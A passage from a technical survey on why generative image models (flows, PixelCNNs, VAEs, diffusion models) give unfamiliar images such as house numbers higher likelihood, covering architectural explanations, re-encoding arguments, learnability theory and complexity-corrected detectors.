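Training favours large scales because every s adds directly to the log-likelihood. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which moves the latent point away from the centre and lowers the latent term. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where −t is close to the old value. In effect, the layer's network has to predict one part of the image from the other, and the likelihood is high when its predictions are accurate.

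A simplified case shows how much prediction accuracy raises the likelihood. Suppose the new values are evaluated directly under a standard normal distribution, and the prediction errors have standard deviation σ. The best choice is s = −log σ, which rescales the errors to a standard deviation of 1. The average log-likelihood per value is then −log σ minus a constant, so halving the errors adds log 2, or one bit. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per value higher than photographs. Prediction errors about half as large as those on photographs would be enough to produce that gap.

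The same reasoning applies to constant-volume flows, which have no scaling. Accurate predictions leave small remainders, which put the image near the centre of the latent space, where these flows place images of house numbers.

### Neighbouring pixels and earlier layers

The mask determines which values a layer changes. RealNVP's early layers use a checkerboard mask, so every changed pixel has unchanged pixels directly beside it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow with two such layers on FashionMNIST and plotted the shifts and scales. Although trained only on clothing, the flow easily predicted the changed pixels of MNIST digits from their neighbours. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour, where the flow predicts that a pixel surrounded by black is also black.

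Other layers in RealNVP and Glow work on the image after it is split into smaller images, each containing every second pixel in both directions. Predicting some of these smaller images from the others again means predicting pixels from their neighbours.

To stop the flow from predicting pixels from their neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer flow on images of clothing, with masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image. On MNIST digits, the first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half poorly, but the next two layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly. A network trained on clothing cannot work out the top of a digit from its original bottom half, so the second layer must use other information. The first layer changes the bottom half by amounts that depend on the top half, so the altered bottom half carries information about the top, which the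 second layer decodes. The researchers call this coupling layer co-adaptation. They suspect that it also occurs with the standard masks, but they demonstrated it only with half-image masks.

The latent codes also look more like copies of the image than descriptions of its content. The edges of a digit are visible in its code at the same positions as in the image. They are clearest when the flow's batch normalization layers, which rescale intermediate values, use statistics from the current batch instead of the training set. The codes of digits then show a clear outline, while the codes of clothing images show no structure. Kirichenko and colleagues think this helps explain the main finding of *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, that the same setting greatly lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar batches but hardly affects that of familiar ones.

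However, the flows learn something about content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on CelebA, replaced the latent values for a 10-by-10 square in the middle of an image with random ones, and ran the flow backwards. A face appeared in the square, even when the rest of the image was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. Knowledge of faces evidently affects the samples much more than it affects the likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues left open how flows generate recognisable images.

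### Changing the masks and the networks

If the architecture determines the likelihood ranking, a different architecture trained on the same data should produce a different ranking. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight-layer RealNVP flows that differed only in their masks. With checkerboard masks, MNIST received higher likelihood than FashionMNIST, and SVHN higher than CelebA, as usual. Half-image masks narrowed the difference but did not reverse it.

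They then designed a cycle-mask, which divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one. Information about a quadrant has to pass through the other three before it can help predict that quadrant, which makes co-adaptation harder. With this mask, FashionMNIST scored higher than MNIST on average, while CelebA remained slightly below SVHN.

Another experiment added a bottleneck to the networks inside the layers. The bottleneck compresses a network's intermediate values to fewer numbers and expands them again, so that the network cannot simply copy pixels from input to output. For FashionMNIST, clothing received higher likelihood than digits at all three widths tested (100, 50 and 10), although the two distributions overlapped more at 100. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits but left that of clothing unchanged. At a width of 10, the middle layers' predictions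 for a digit began to resemble clothing. For CelebA, with widths of 150, 80 and 30, the ranking improved, but SVHN still received slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

Kirichenko and colleagues present these comparisons as histograms, without AUROCs, and acknowledge that the changes do not fully solve the problem. The results are better evidence for the proposed mechanisms than for using either design as a detector. They also agree with Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiment, in which fully connected layers improved Glow's ranking of clothes and digits but made its fit much worse.

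### Features in place of pixels

Flows might do better if their inputs already described content. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features it extracts from each image. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
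| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The number of dimensions fell by less than half, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But the experiment also replaced the flow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones, and the classifier had been trained on about a million labelled photographs. Much of the improvement may come from the classifier.

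The weakest result, 0.733 on SVHN, suggests that the flow may fail to use some of the information in the features. Kim and Yoon scored images by their distance to the nearest training images in the features of another ImageNet classifier, with no density model, and got 0.971 on the same pair. The classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough. Researchers have nevertheless kept applying flows to features. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), for example, describes a detector that applies a RealNVP-style flow to features from a medical image model.

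Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two tables of particle-physics measurements, whose columns are more meaningful than single pixels. Flows trained on one class of event gave the other class lower likelihood on average, with AUROCs from 0.707 to 0.876. Kim and colleagues likewise found later that the inversion is rare in tabular data.

### Autoregressive models with a small field of view

If local patterns dominate the likelihood, a model restricted to local patterns should score unfamiliar images about as well as a full model. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this directly. Their local autoregressive model predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most h rows or columns away. With h = 3, that is 24 pixels. Its samples have plausible textures but show nothing recognisable. They compared it with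 a full PixelCNN, in bits per dimension:

| Training data | Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 |

On familiar photographs, what the full model had learned beyond a radius of three pixels saved 0.13 bits per value, or about 400 bits per image (4% of the total). On house numbers (SVHN), it saved nothing. The full model therefore does distinguish the two datasets by their larger structure, but house numbers have an advantage of about 3,040 bits, more than seven times those 400 bits. Dividing the full model's likelihood by the local model's leaves mainly the contribution of the larger structure. This ratio had an AUROC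 of 0.969 on SVHN, compared with 0.113 for the full likelihood.

Enlarging the neighbourhood helped only with familiar images. As h rose from 2 to 5, the score on FashionMNIST improved from 2.93 to 2.88, while the score on MNIST worsened from 1.48 to 1.51. Zhang and colleagues conclude that datasets share local features but not larger ones, and that learning the larger ones too closely makes a model worse on other datasets.

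This is bad for detection but useful for compression. Zhang and colleagues turned the local model into a lossless image compressor of only 2.75 megabytes. Trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles, it needed 2.13 bits per value for house numbers and 3.24 for full-size ImageNet photographs, compared with 2.93 and 3.51 for FLIF, a general-purpose image compressor. The local patterns it learned evidently apply to very different images.

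Schirrmeister and colleagues found much the same in flows. Small Glow models trained on patches of 8 by 8 pixels ranked images almost exactly as full Glow models did, with correlations above 0.95. Even a crude score based only on how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbors correlated above 0.83 with the likelihood under Glow.

### Low-level features in VAEs

The likelihoods of VAEs also depend heavily on low-level features, even though VAEs have no coupling layers and do not predict pixels in sequence. Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then compared the features their encoders extracted from the same images. Features from the early layers were strongly correlated between the two models, and the correlation fell in later layers. The model trained on clothing could also reconstruct digits surprisingly well.

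The likelihood bound depends mostly on these shared features. Its penalty term sums contributions from every hidden variable, and hierarchical VAEs usually have far more variables in the lowest layers than in the highest, so the few variables that represent content have little effect on the total. Here the bias comes from the relative sizes of the layers, which designers choose for other reasons.

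### Architecture and entropy

The architectural account mostly supplies a mechanism for the entropy account. Entropy is a property of the images, so the architecture can only affect the KL divergence from the unfamiliar data to the model. Shared local patterns explain why this divergence is so small for house numbers under Glow, which the entropy account does not explain. Most of what makes house numbers easy to compress is also present in photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem classify the architectural explanation as a failure of model fit and consider such explanations complementary to their own.

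Kirichenko and colleagues accept that typicality explains how a model can produce good samples while giving its highest likelihood to other inputs. But they object that it does not explain why those inputs are structured images, such as house numbers.

The entropy and architecture explanations lead to different expectations when the model changes but the datasets stay the same. New masks and narrower networks changed the likelihood ranking while the entropies stayed fixed, so entropy alone cannot determine the ranking. Coupling layers are not necessary for the inversion either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* found it with a plain Gaussian, which has no masks or layers. The linear relations that a Gaussian captures are strongest between neighbouring pixels.

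The common factor is probably that nearly every image model learns local correlations, because these account for most of the achievable likelihood. If larger structure accounts for only about 4% of the total, training for likelihood does little to improve how well a model represents it. In that case, the objective contributes somewhat more to the problem than Kirichenko and colleagues suggest.

### Newer flows

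Kirichenko and colleagues expected their conclusions to extend to flows without coupling layers, but did not test this. Later results are mixed. ResFlow uses no masks; each layer adds a correction to the whole image, limited in strength so that the layer stays invertible. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, it did even worse than RealNVP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But it ranked most FashionMNIST and MNIST images correctly, a pair on which RealNVP and Glow had scored only 0.108 and 0.133. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

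Continuous flows have no coupling layers either, and they show the inversion on sound as well as images. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found it in a flow for speech synthesis and attributed it to the same preference for low-level structure. The likelihood averages over a whole recording, so a fault in a single sound may barely change it. They instead measured how the flow transforms each speech sound separately, which detected mispronunciations better than likelihood did.

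Interest in flows declined around 2021 and revived in 2025 with TARFlow, a model from Apple, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). TARFlow divides an image into patches and processes them with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) gives the formula for one layer:

new patch = (old patch − μ) · e^(−α),

where μ and α depend only on the patches earlier in the sequence. This has the same form as a coupling layer, so accurate prediction should again allow a large scale and a high likelihood. The order of the patches changes between layers, which may also allow one layer to pass information to another.

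TARFlow trains on images with added noise, as *Flowing Backwards* (2025) describes, and this difference could weaken the effect. No prediction can be more accurate than the noise allows, which limits how much likelihood the model can gain from perfectly smooth areas. It is unknown whether this limit is strict enough to prevent the inversion, because nobody appears to have published a test of TARFlow's likelihoods on unfamiliar images.

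## Whether a perfect density model could detect anomalies

If a flow's architecture affects which unfamiliar images get high likelihood, a better model might solve the problem. Two papers disagree about this. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that even a model with exactly the right density could fail, because density depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that the observed failures come from errors in the models. Both papers conclude that no detector can be reliable without assumptions about the anomalies, and later theoretical work has identified some sufficient assumptions.

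### How re-encoding changes density

Le Lan and Dinh start from classification. A computer can store a photograph of a dog as pixel values or in any other format from which it can recover those values. It shows a dog either way, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should assign the same label in both formats. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, under the same ideal conditions, whether an anomaly detector flags an input should not depend on which continuous, invertible encoding represents it.

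Density does not meet this standard. If f re-encodes x as z = f(x), then

density of z = density of x / |det J(x)|,

which is the formula that flows use. Density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where f squeezes them together. If f only shifts and rescales the values, the determinant is the same everywhere and the ranking of inputs stays the same. With other encodings, two inputs can swap places in the ranking. A threshold can then accept an input in one encoding and reject it in another, even if the model is perfect in both.

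Suppose one-dimensional data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, so a threshold could reject x = 4. Replacing each x with the cumulative distribution function Φ(x), the share of the data below x, turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.99997. The slope of Φ at x is the density at x, so the change-of-variables formula divides the density by itself. The new density is 1 at every point between 0 and 1.

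A threshold on this density must accept every input or reject every input. The typicality test also fails, because the log-density and the entropy are both 0, which makes every input, and every batch of any size, perfectly typical. Φ is invertible, so no information is lost, and values above 4 still have a probability of 0.00003. But after the change, they occupy an interval that has the same probability as any other interval of equal width.

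The same construction works when each data point has many values. It replaces each value with its cumulative probability given the values before it, and the transformed data is uniformly distributed over a high-dimensional cube.

### Arbitrary rankings

Le Lan and Dinh prove two more general results. The first is that an encoding exists for almost any ranking one might want. Let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate of x except the last, and replace the last one with

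∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, taken from 0 to x_D.

The slope of this integral is p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. The designer of the encoding can therefore give every input whatever density they choose by changing only one coordinate.

The second result shows that fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps images to a standard bell curve, does not solve this problem in two or more dimensions. For any two inputs, there is a re-encoding that swaps them but leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small region containing both points by an angle that falls to zero at the region's edge, and then undoes the first step. A bell curve over the latent codes therefore does not determine which images belong near its centre.

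This second result implies that no useful detector can meet the standard using only the distribution of the training data, whether or not it uses density. Swapping two inputs leaves that distribution unchanged, so a detector that meets the standard must give both inputs the same verdict. This holds for any pair, so the detector must treat all inputs alike. The result is a good argument that detectors need some further source of knowledge, but it does not show that density in pixel space is an especially bad choice.

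### Whether pixel values are a special encoding

The argument matters in practice only if densities differ enough between ordinary encodings, because nobody stores photographs in an encoding designed to defeat a density threshold. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to a common alternative, hue, saturation and brightness. They calculated that the conversion lowered log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image.

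The difference between those two figures is larger than the 1.075 bits that separated photographs from house numbers in the 2018 Glow experiment. For a pixel whose largest and smallest colour values are M and m, on a scale from 0 to 1, the conversion multiplies the density by 6M(M − m), so dark and greyish pixels lose the most density. The test covered only CIFAR-10 images, so it does not show whether the conversion would reverse the average ranking of photographs and house numbers.

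Pixel values also reflect earlier choices that were not intended to make anomalies improbable. Le Lan and Dinh point out that manufacturers tuned the colour response of film and sensors to particular reference images, and that cameras and dataset builders process and shrink pictures in various ways.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in which density in ordinary pixel space conflicts with what people see. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all in very dark shades. About one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints a much smaller probability for white, but the densities it reports require about 1/1,001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the dark pixels are spread over a colour region 1,000 times larger than the white region, so the two groups have the same density, about 0.001. The grey has density 0.0001, and a density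 threshold and the typicality test both flag only the grey. The grey pixels really are the rarest of the three groups, so the example is weaker evidence against density-based detection than it looks. It still shows that people judge a colour by how far it is from the others, which density does not measure.

### Discrete data

The argument applies to densities, but much of the evidence for likelihood inversion comes from models that assign probabilities. When each possible image has its own probability, relabelling the images doesn't change those probabilities. For example, if a computer relabelled all 16.8 million colours of a pixel by hue and saturation, a perfect discrete model would give every image the same probability as before. Yet PixelCNN models show the inversion, and likelihood barely separated known from unknown bacteria in DNA sequences, so the choice of coordinates cannot be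 the cause in either case.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their method does not apply directly to discrete data, but reply that someone still has to decide which inputs count as different. In text, for example, the probability of a sentence depends on how a program divides it into tokens and whether it treats "run" and "running" as one word. This is a fair point about comparing encodings that differ in which inputs they treat as the same. But in the standard image experiments, the familiar and unfamiliar images use the same 256 levels, so their argument does not explain why one group scores higher.

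### Stating what the anomalies look like

Le Lan and Dinh propose stating the prior knowledge explicitly, for instance with a likelihood ratio (they call it a density ratio) whose background model describes where anomalies are likely to be. Re-encoding the data divides both densities by the same determinant, so the ratio doesn't change.

In practice, the dependence can return through the background model. Dauncey and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues trained their background model on images with random pixels replaced by draws from a uniform distribution. Those draws are uniform only in the original pixel values.

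Particle physicists face the same choice of coordinates when they search collision data for signs of unknown particles. In collisions that produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, researchers may describe each jet by its mass m or by log m, and both are standard. If p is the density over the two masses, the density over their logarithms is p · m₁ · m₂. The factor m₁ · m₂ raises the density of heavy jets relative to light ones. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) trained a flow on each version of simulated two-jet data and used each flow to select the 1% of ordinary events with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

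Kasieczka and colleagues also tested a ratio-based method, which trains a classifier to separate a sample of ordinary events from a second sample that contains some new ones. The classifier's output then estimates a density ratio. In a simple example with bell curves, this method performed equally well in every encoding, while a flow failed after the cumulative distribution function had made the background uniform. A third encoding made the flow systematically discard the signal. However, the ratio method needs a sample with enough anomalies, which made up 10% of the sample in this example. Kasieczka and colleagues do not recommend giving up density methods, which can work when anomalies are much rarer, but they advise testing several sets of coordinates.

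Dauncey and colleagues removed the determinant in another way, by using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient measures how strongly one training step on an input would change the model. The determinant depends on the input but not on the parameters, so it vanishes from the gradient. Their detector measures the size of the gradient in each layer and flags inputs with an unusual combination of sizes.

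The gradient method does not depend on how the data are encoded, but it still did not detect anomalies reliably. With diffusion models trained on CelebA and tested on single CIFAR-10 images, it had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.697 for the typicality test. With models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it scored 0.557, while the typicality test scored 0.901. The gradient also depends on how the network's parameters are defined. Dauncey and colleagues prove that rescaling whole layers does not affect their score, but other changes to how the parameters are defined could.

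Zhang and Wischik distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection. They consider low density a reasonable sign of an outlier, meaning an extreme value under one distribution. OOD detection means deciding which of two distributions an input came from, and the second may produce values that are not extreme under the first. Even outlier detection depends on the choice of coordinates, as the example with Φ shows.

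### No detector works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also conclude that assumptions are needed, but by a different argument. They prove that for essentially any score, even one that uses the true distribution P of familiar inputs, there is another distribution Q that the score separates from P no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The proof groups inputs by their score. A score is a single number, so many inputs normally share each value. The proof then builds Q by moving probability between inputs in the same group, keeping each group's total the same as under P. Q differs from P but produces the same distribution of scores. Any threshold therefore rejects the same share of inputs from both, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The construction requires only that probability can be moved within at least one group.

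Log-density can fail to distinguish anomalies from samples of P. If P is a round bell curve in two dimensions, all points at the same distance from the centre have the same density. We can therefore take random draws from P and rotate each one about the centre until its two coordinates are equal, without changing the distribution of log-densities. The rotated points all lie on one line, which a set of draws from P would not do. The typicality test also fails to detect them, because it uses only the log-density. Something similar happened with the PixelCNN whose likelihoods for clothing and NotMNIST letters were almost the same.

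The theorem covers every detector that examines one input at a time, including classifiers. But Q depends on the score and may never occur in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that density must fail to detect images of house numbers.

### The typical set as an arbitrary choice

Zhang and colleagues also criticise the view that house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set. One objection is that other sets would serve equally well. If a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses contains sequences with about 75 heads but not the sequence of all heads. Replacing one sequence that has 75 heads with the all-heads sequence, which is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable, gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. If a good set only has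 to be small and contain nearly all the probability, there is no reason to prefer the typical set.

Members of the typical set are distinguished by having almost equal probability, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why this should matter for anomalies. A defender of typicality tests could reply that rejecting inputs with very high likelihoods causes few false alarms and catches any anomalies among them. That is a practical reason to use the test, but it depends on a guess about where anomalies lie.

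Their other objections concern the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce. If house numbers have positive density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, the supports overlap, and no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly. This is true, but the unavoidable errors would never occur in practice if the overlap had a probability as small as the 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ that Glow gave to house numbers.

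When the supports overlap, a worse model can also detect anomalies better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of images and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted the samples less well than the true source (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but separated them from celebrity faces slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96). Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strange consequence of assuming overlap. The result also illustrates Le Lan and Dinh's claim, since the exact density was not the best detector.

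### How small an error is enough

Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the supports do not overlap, because nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number even after infinitely many draws. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a threshold on it would detect all of them. Re-encoding the images would not change this, because zero divided by any determinant is still zero. A model that gives house numbers high likelihood would therefore have estimated the density incorrectly.

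Such a model can still generate good images and predict new photographs well, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose a million familiar inputs are equally probable, at 10⁻⁶ each, and there are 10,000 possible anomalies. A model takes 1% of the probability from the familiar inputs and spreads it evenly over the anomalies. Each anomaly then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each familiar input. Yet 99% of samples are still familiar, and the log-likelihood of familiar inputs has fallen by only 0.01 nats, from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 possible anomalies instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and this lowers the log-likelihood of familiar inputs by only 0.0001 nats.

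In general, the share of probability that has to move is about the number of anomalies divided by the number of familiar inputs. The Glow results suggest that this share could be extremely small for images. If house numbers are about as varied as a set of 2⁶³²⁰ equally likely images, and photographs as a set of 2¹⁰⁶⁴⁰, the share is about 2⁻⁴³²⁰. No test on samples or new photographs could detect an error that small. Glow gave house numbers a share of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, which is far larger than necessary but still too small to detect.

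Dauncey and colleagues make a similar argument from volume. They show that all MNIST digits fit into a region of smooth images occupying less than 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images, so even a tiny share of a model's probability could produce a high density there. But their bound is too loose to show how small that share could be. A model that put all its probability in a region of that volume would have an average density of 10¹¹⁶ there, whereas Glow gives clothing a density of about 10¹¹⁹⁰ on the same scale. The argument therefore requires the digits to occupy a far smaller region. They probably do, but the bound doesn't establish this.

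Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can rank datasets correctly if trained to, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for PixelCNN++ with clothing and MNIST digits. This training raised the AUROC from 0.097 under ordinary training to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the inversion to the combination of architecture and maximum-likelihood training. They also suggest that the typicality test works because it corrects for a known error in the models, rather than because the typical set is the right definition of normal.

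### Where the two papers conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the papers answering different questions. Le Lan and Dinh ask whether a correct density guarantees detection, and Zhang and colleagues ask why existing models failed. A correct density could detect images of house numbers even if it isn't guaranteed to detect anomalies in general. The papers agree that a designer has to make some assumption about the anomalies, and that a density ratio is a good way to do so if the background distribution is right.

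They conflict over whether the true density is zero at images of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and argue that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs would make it so. This is formally correct, but the resulting density could be extremely small. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and an image differs from every possible photograph by 20 levels at each of its 3,072 values, its log-density is more than 600,000 nats below that of an ordinary noisy photograph. Only a very extreme encoding could reverse such a gap. The uniform noise that researchers usually add before training creates no overlap, because it keeps each digital image in its own unit cube.

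Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can directly test whether the supports overlap. Kamkari and colleagues side with them and expect the true density of unfamiliar images to be close to zero. Kim and Yoon (2026) still cite Le Lan and Dinh for the claim that the paradox can arise with a perfect model.

Some existing results suggest that estimation error causes the inversion. A distribution has only one density in a given encoding, so it can rank any two images in only one way. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the average ranking of clothes and digits by changing a flow's masks, and Zhang and colleagues reversed it with a change in training that hardly affected the fit. At least one model in each comparison must therefore be badly wrong about the digits. Together with the inversion in discrete models, these results make it hard to attribute the inversion to the encoding, although they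 do not prove that the models with the inversion are the wrong ones.

However, the error is probably not random. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, 2025) trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet and found that they gave almost identical log-probabilities to the same images. If this also holds for unfamiliar images, the error must come from something the networks share, such as their architecture, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. They also found that log-probability varies widely among ordinary ImageNet photographs, and is highest for sparse images and lowest for dense textures. This is further evidence against treating photographs as a thin shell of nearly equal likelihood.

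Better models may not settle the dispute. If inversion is an estimation error, it should eventually disappear as models improve, but the error involves so little probability that even large gains in likelihood could leave it unchanged. A cleaner test would be to train models on images from an artificial generator that can never produce a certain kind of simple image. The true density of those images would be zero in every encoding, so if the models still gave them high likelihood, estimation error would be the only possible explanation. Wang and colleagues have already built the opposite case, a VAE whose simplified outputs should have high density under the true source. Together, the two cases would show that both mechanisms are possible, but not which one applies to real photographs.

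### When detection can be learned

The theorem of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assumes that the detector knows the distribution of familiar inputs. Real systems have to learn it from examples, which makes detection harder. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its model class can achieve, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

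Detection is not learnable in this sense if all pairs are allowed. Fang and colleagues show that even when the supports never overlap, detection often remains unlearnable for model classes of limited flexibility, including ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. They obtain similar results for the AUROC.

Detection with separate supports becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the model class contains almost every possible rule. The number of digital images of a given size is finite but can be enormous. There are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and without further assumptions, an algorithm would have to see nearly every familiar image before it could safely accept that image. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

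*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution, but separate supports still do not guarantee learnability. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a rule that avoids accepting anomalies under every pair must reject too many familiar inputs. If a share α of inputs are anomalies, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) for some pair. With 10% anomalies, that is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting every input. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

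Garov and Chaudhuri then identify extra conditions under which detection becomes learnable in the relaxed sense:

| Condition, in addition to separate supports | Rule that works |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance apart | Accept anything within that distance of a training example |
| The density of familiar inputs changes no faster than a known rate | Estimate the density and accept where it is high enough |
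| The density of unfamiliar inputs changes no faster than a known rate | Accept anything sufficiently close to a training example |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Accept anything in the smallest convex region around the training examples |

A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the first three conditions, a known limit on the size of the familiar region also restores a fixed bound on the number of examples needed. The fourth condition has no such bound, because most familiar inputs may lie very close to the region's edge, where a finite sample covers little.

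The second condition gives Bishop's threshold a guarantee, but a weak one for images, because covering a region of 3,072 dimensions can take an astronomical number of training examples. Dividing each dimension in half already creates 2³⁰⁷² cells. The conditions also depend on the encoding. Re-encoding can bring two groups of inputs closer together, make a smooth density jagged, or make a convex region non-convex. Anyone who relies on one of these conditions therefore assumes that distance or smoothness in the chosen encoding is related to which inputs are abnormal. Le Lan and Dinh want designers to state this kind of assumption.

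## Diffusion models and images of very high density

Diffusion models generate far more convincing images than the flows and PixelCNNs of 2018, and they tend to fit photographs better. Guth and colleagues list published scores for 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, where Glow needs 3.81 bits per dimension and a 2021 diffusion model needs 3.40, although differences in how researchers prepare the images can change scores by as much. Likelihood inversion persists despite the better fit. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 can still give house numbers higher likelihood than photographs, and the most probable images researchers have found in such models are blank, blurry or cartoon-like.

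### From noise removal to likelihood

Training a diffusion model starts with damaging its images. The training program mixes an image x with random noise ε at many different strengths,

noisy image = a · x + b · ε,

where a shrinks and b grows as the noise gets stronger. A network learns to estimate ε from the noisy image. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

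The errors in these estimates also give a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ C − ½ · sum over noise levels of w · average of |ε̂ − ε|².

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate, w is a weight for each noise level, and C is almost the same for every image. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if the network can easily tell the noise from the picture. This is easier for a photo of a plain wall than for one of gravel, whose texture resembles faint noise.

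The exact likelihood can also be computed, using a deterministic version of the process that moves each image along a smooth path to a point of pure noise. This version makes the model a continuous normalizing flow, whose log-density comes from adding up how much space expands or shrinks along the path. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) reports that the bound and the exact value correlate strongly for models of CIFAR-10.

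Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used the bound as a detector. They also tried subtracting each image's compressed size, as in the compressor score. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Corrected for compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 0.516 |
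| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 |

The 0.091 is hardly better than the 0.075 that Choi and Jang got from Glow in 2018. The inversion again occurs in only one direction, and correcting for complexity fixes that direction but makes the other worse.

### Complexity at low noise levels

In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) looked at which terms of the bound favour simple images. They trained a model on FashionMNIST and plotted its average error at each noise level. At low levels the error was smaller for MNIST digits than for clothing, but at higher levels, where only large shapes survive the noise, it was smaller for clothing. The low-noise terms therefore depend heavily on how simple an image is, whether or not it is familiar.

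Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio uses these terms as a built-in reference model:

score = average error at low noise levels − average error at all noise levels.

A low score marks an image as abnormal. A simple unfamiliar image has a small error at low noise and a larger error at higher noise, so its score is low. The method needs only one model, but the designer has to choose which noise levels count as low. Goodier and Campbell tried cut-offs from a half to a twentieth of the noise steps, on 1,000 images from each dataset. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.784 with the full bound to between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the cut-off. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.941 to 0.964 with the best cut-off.

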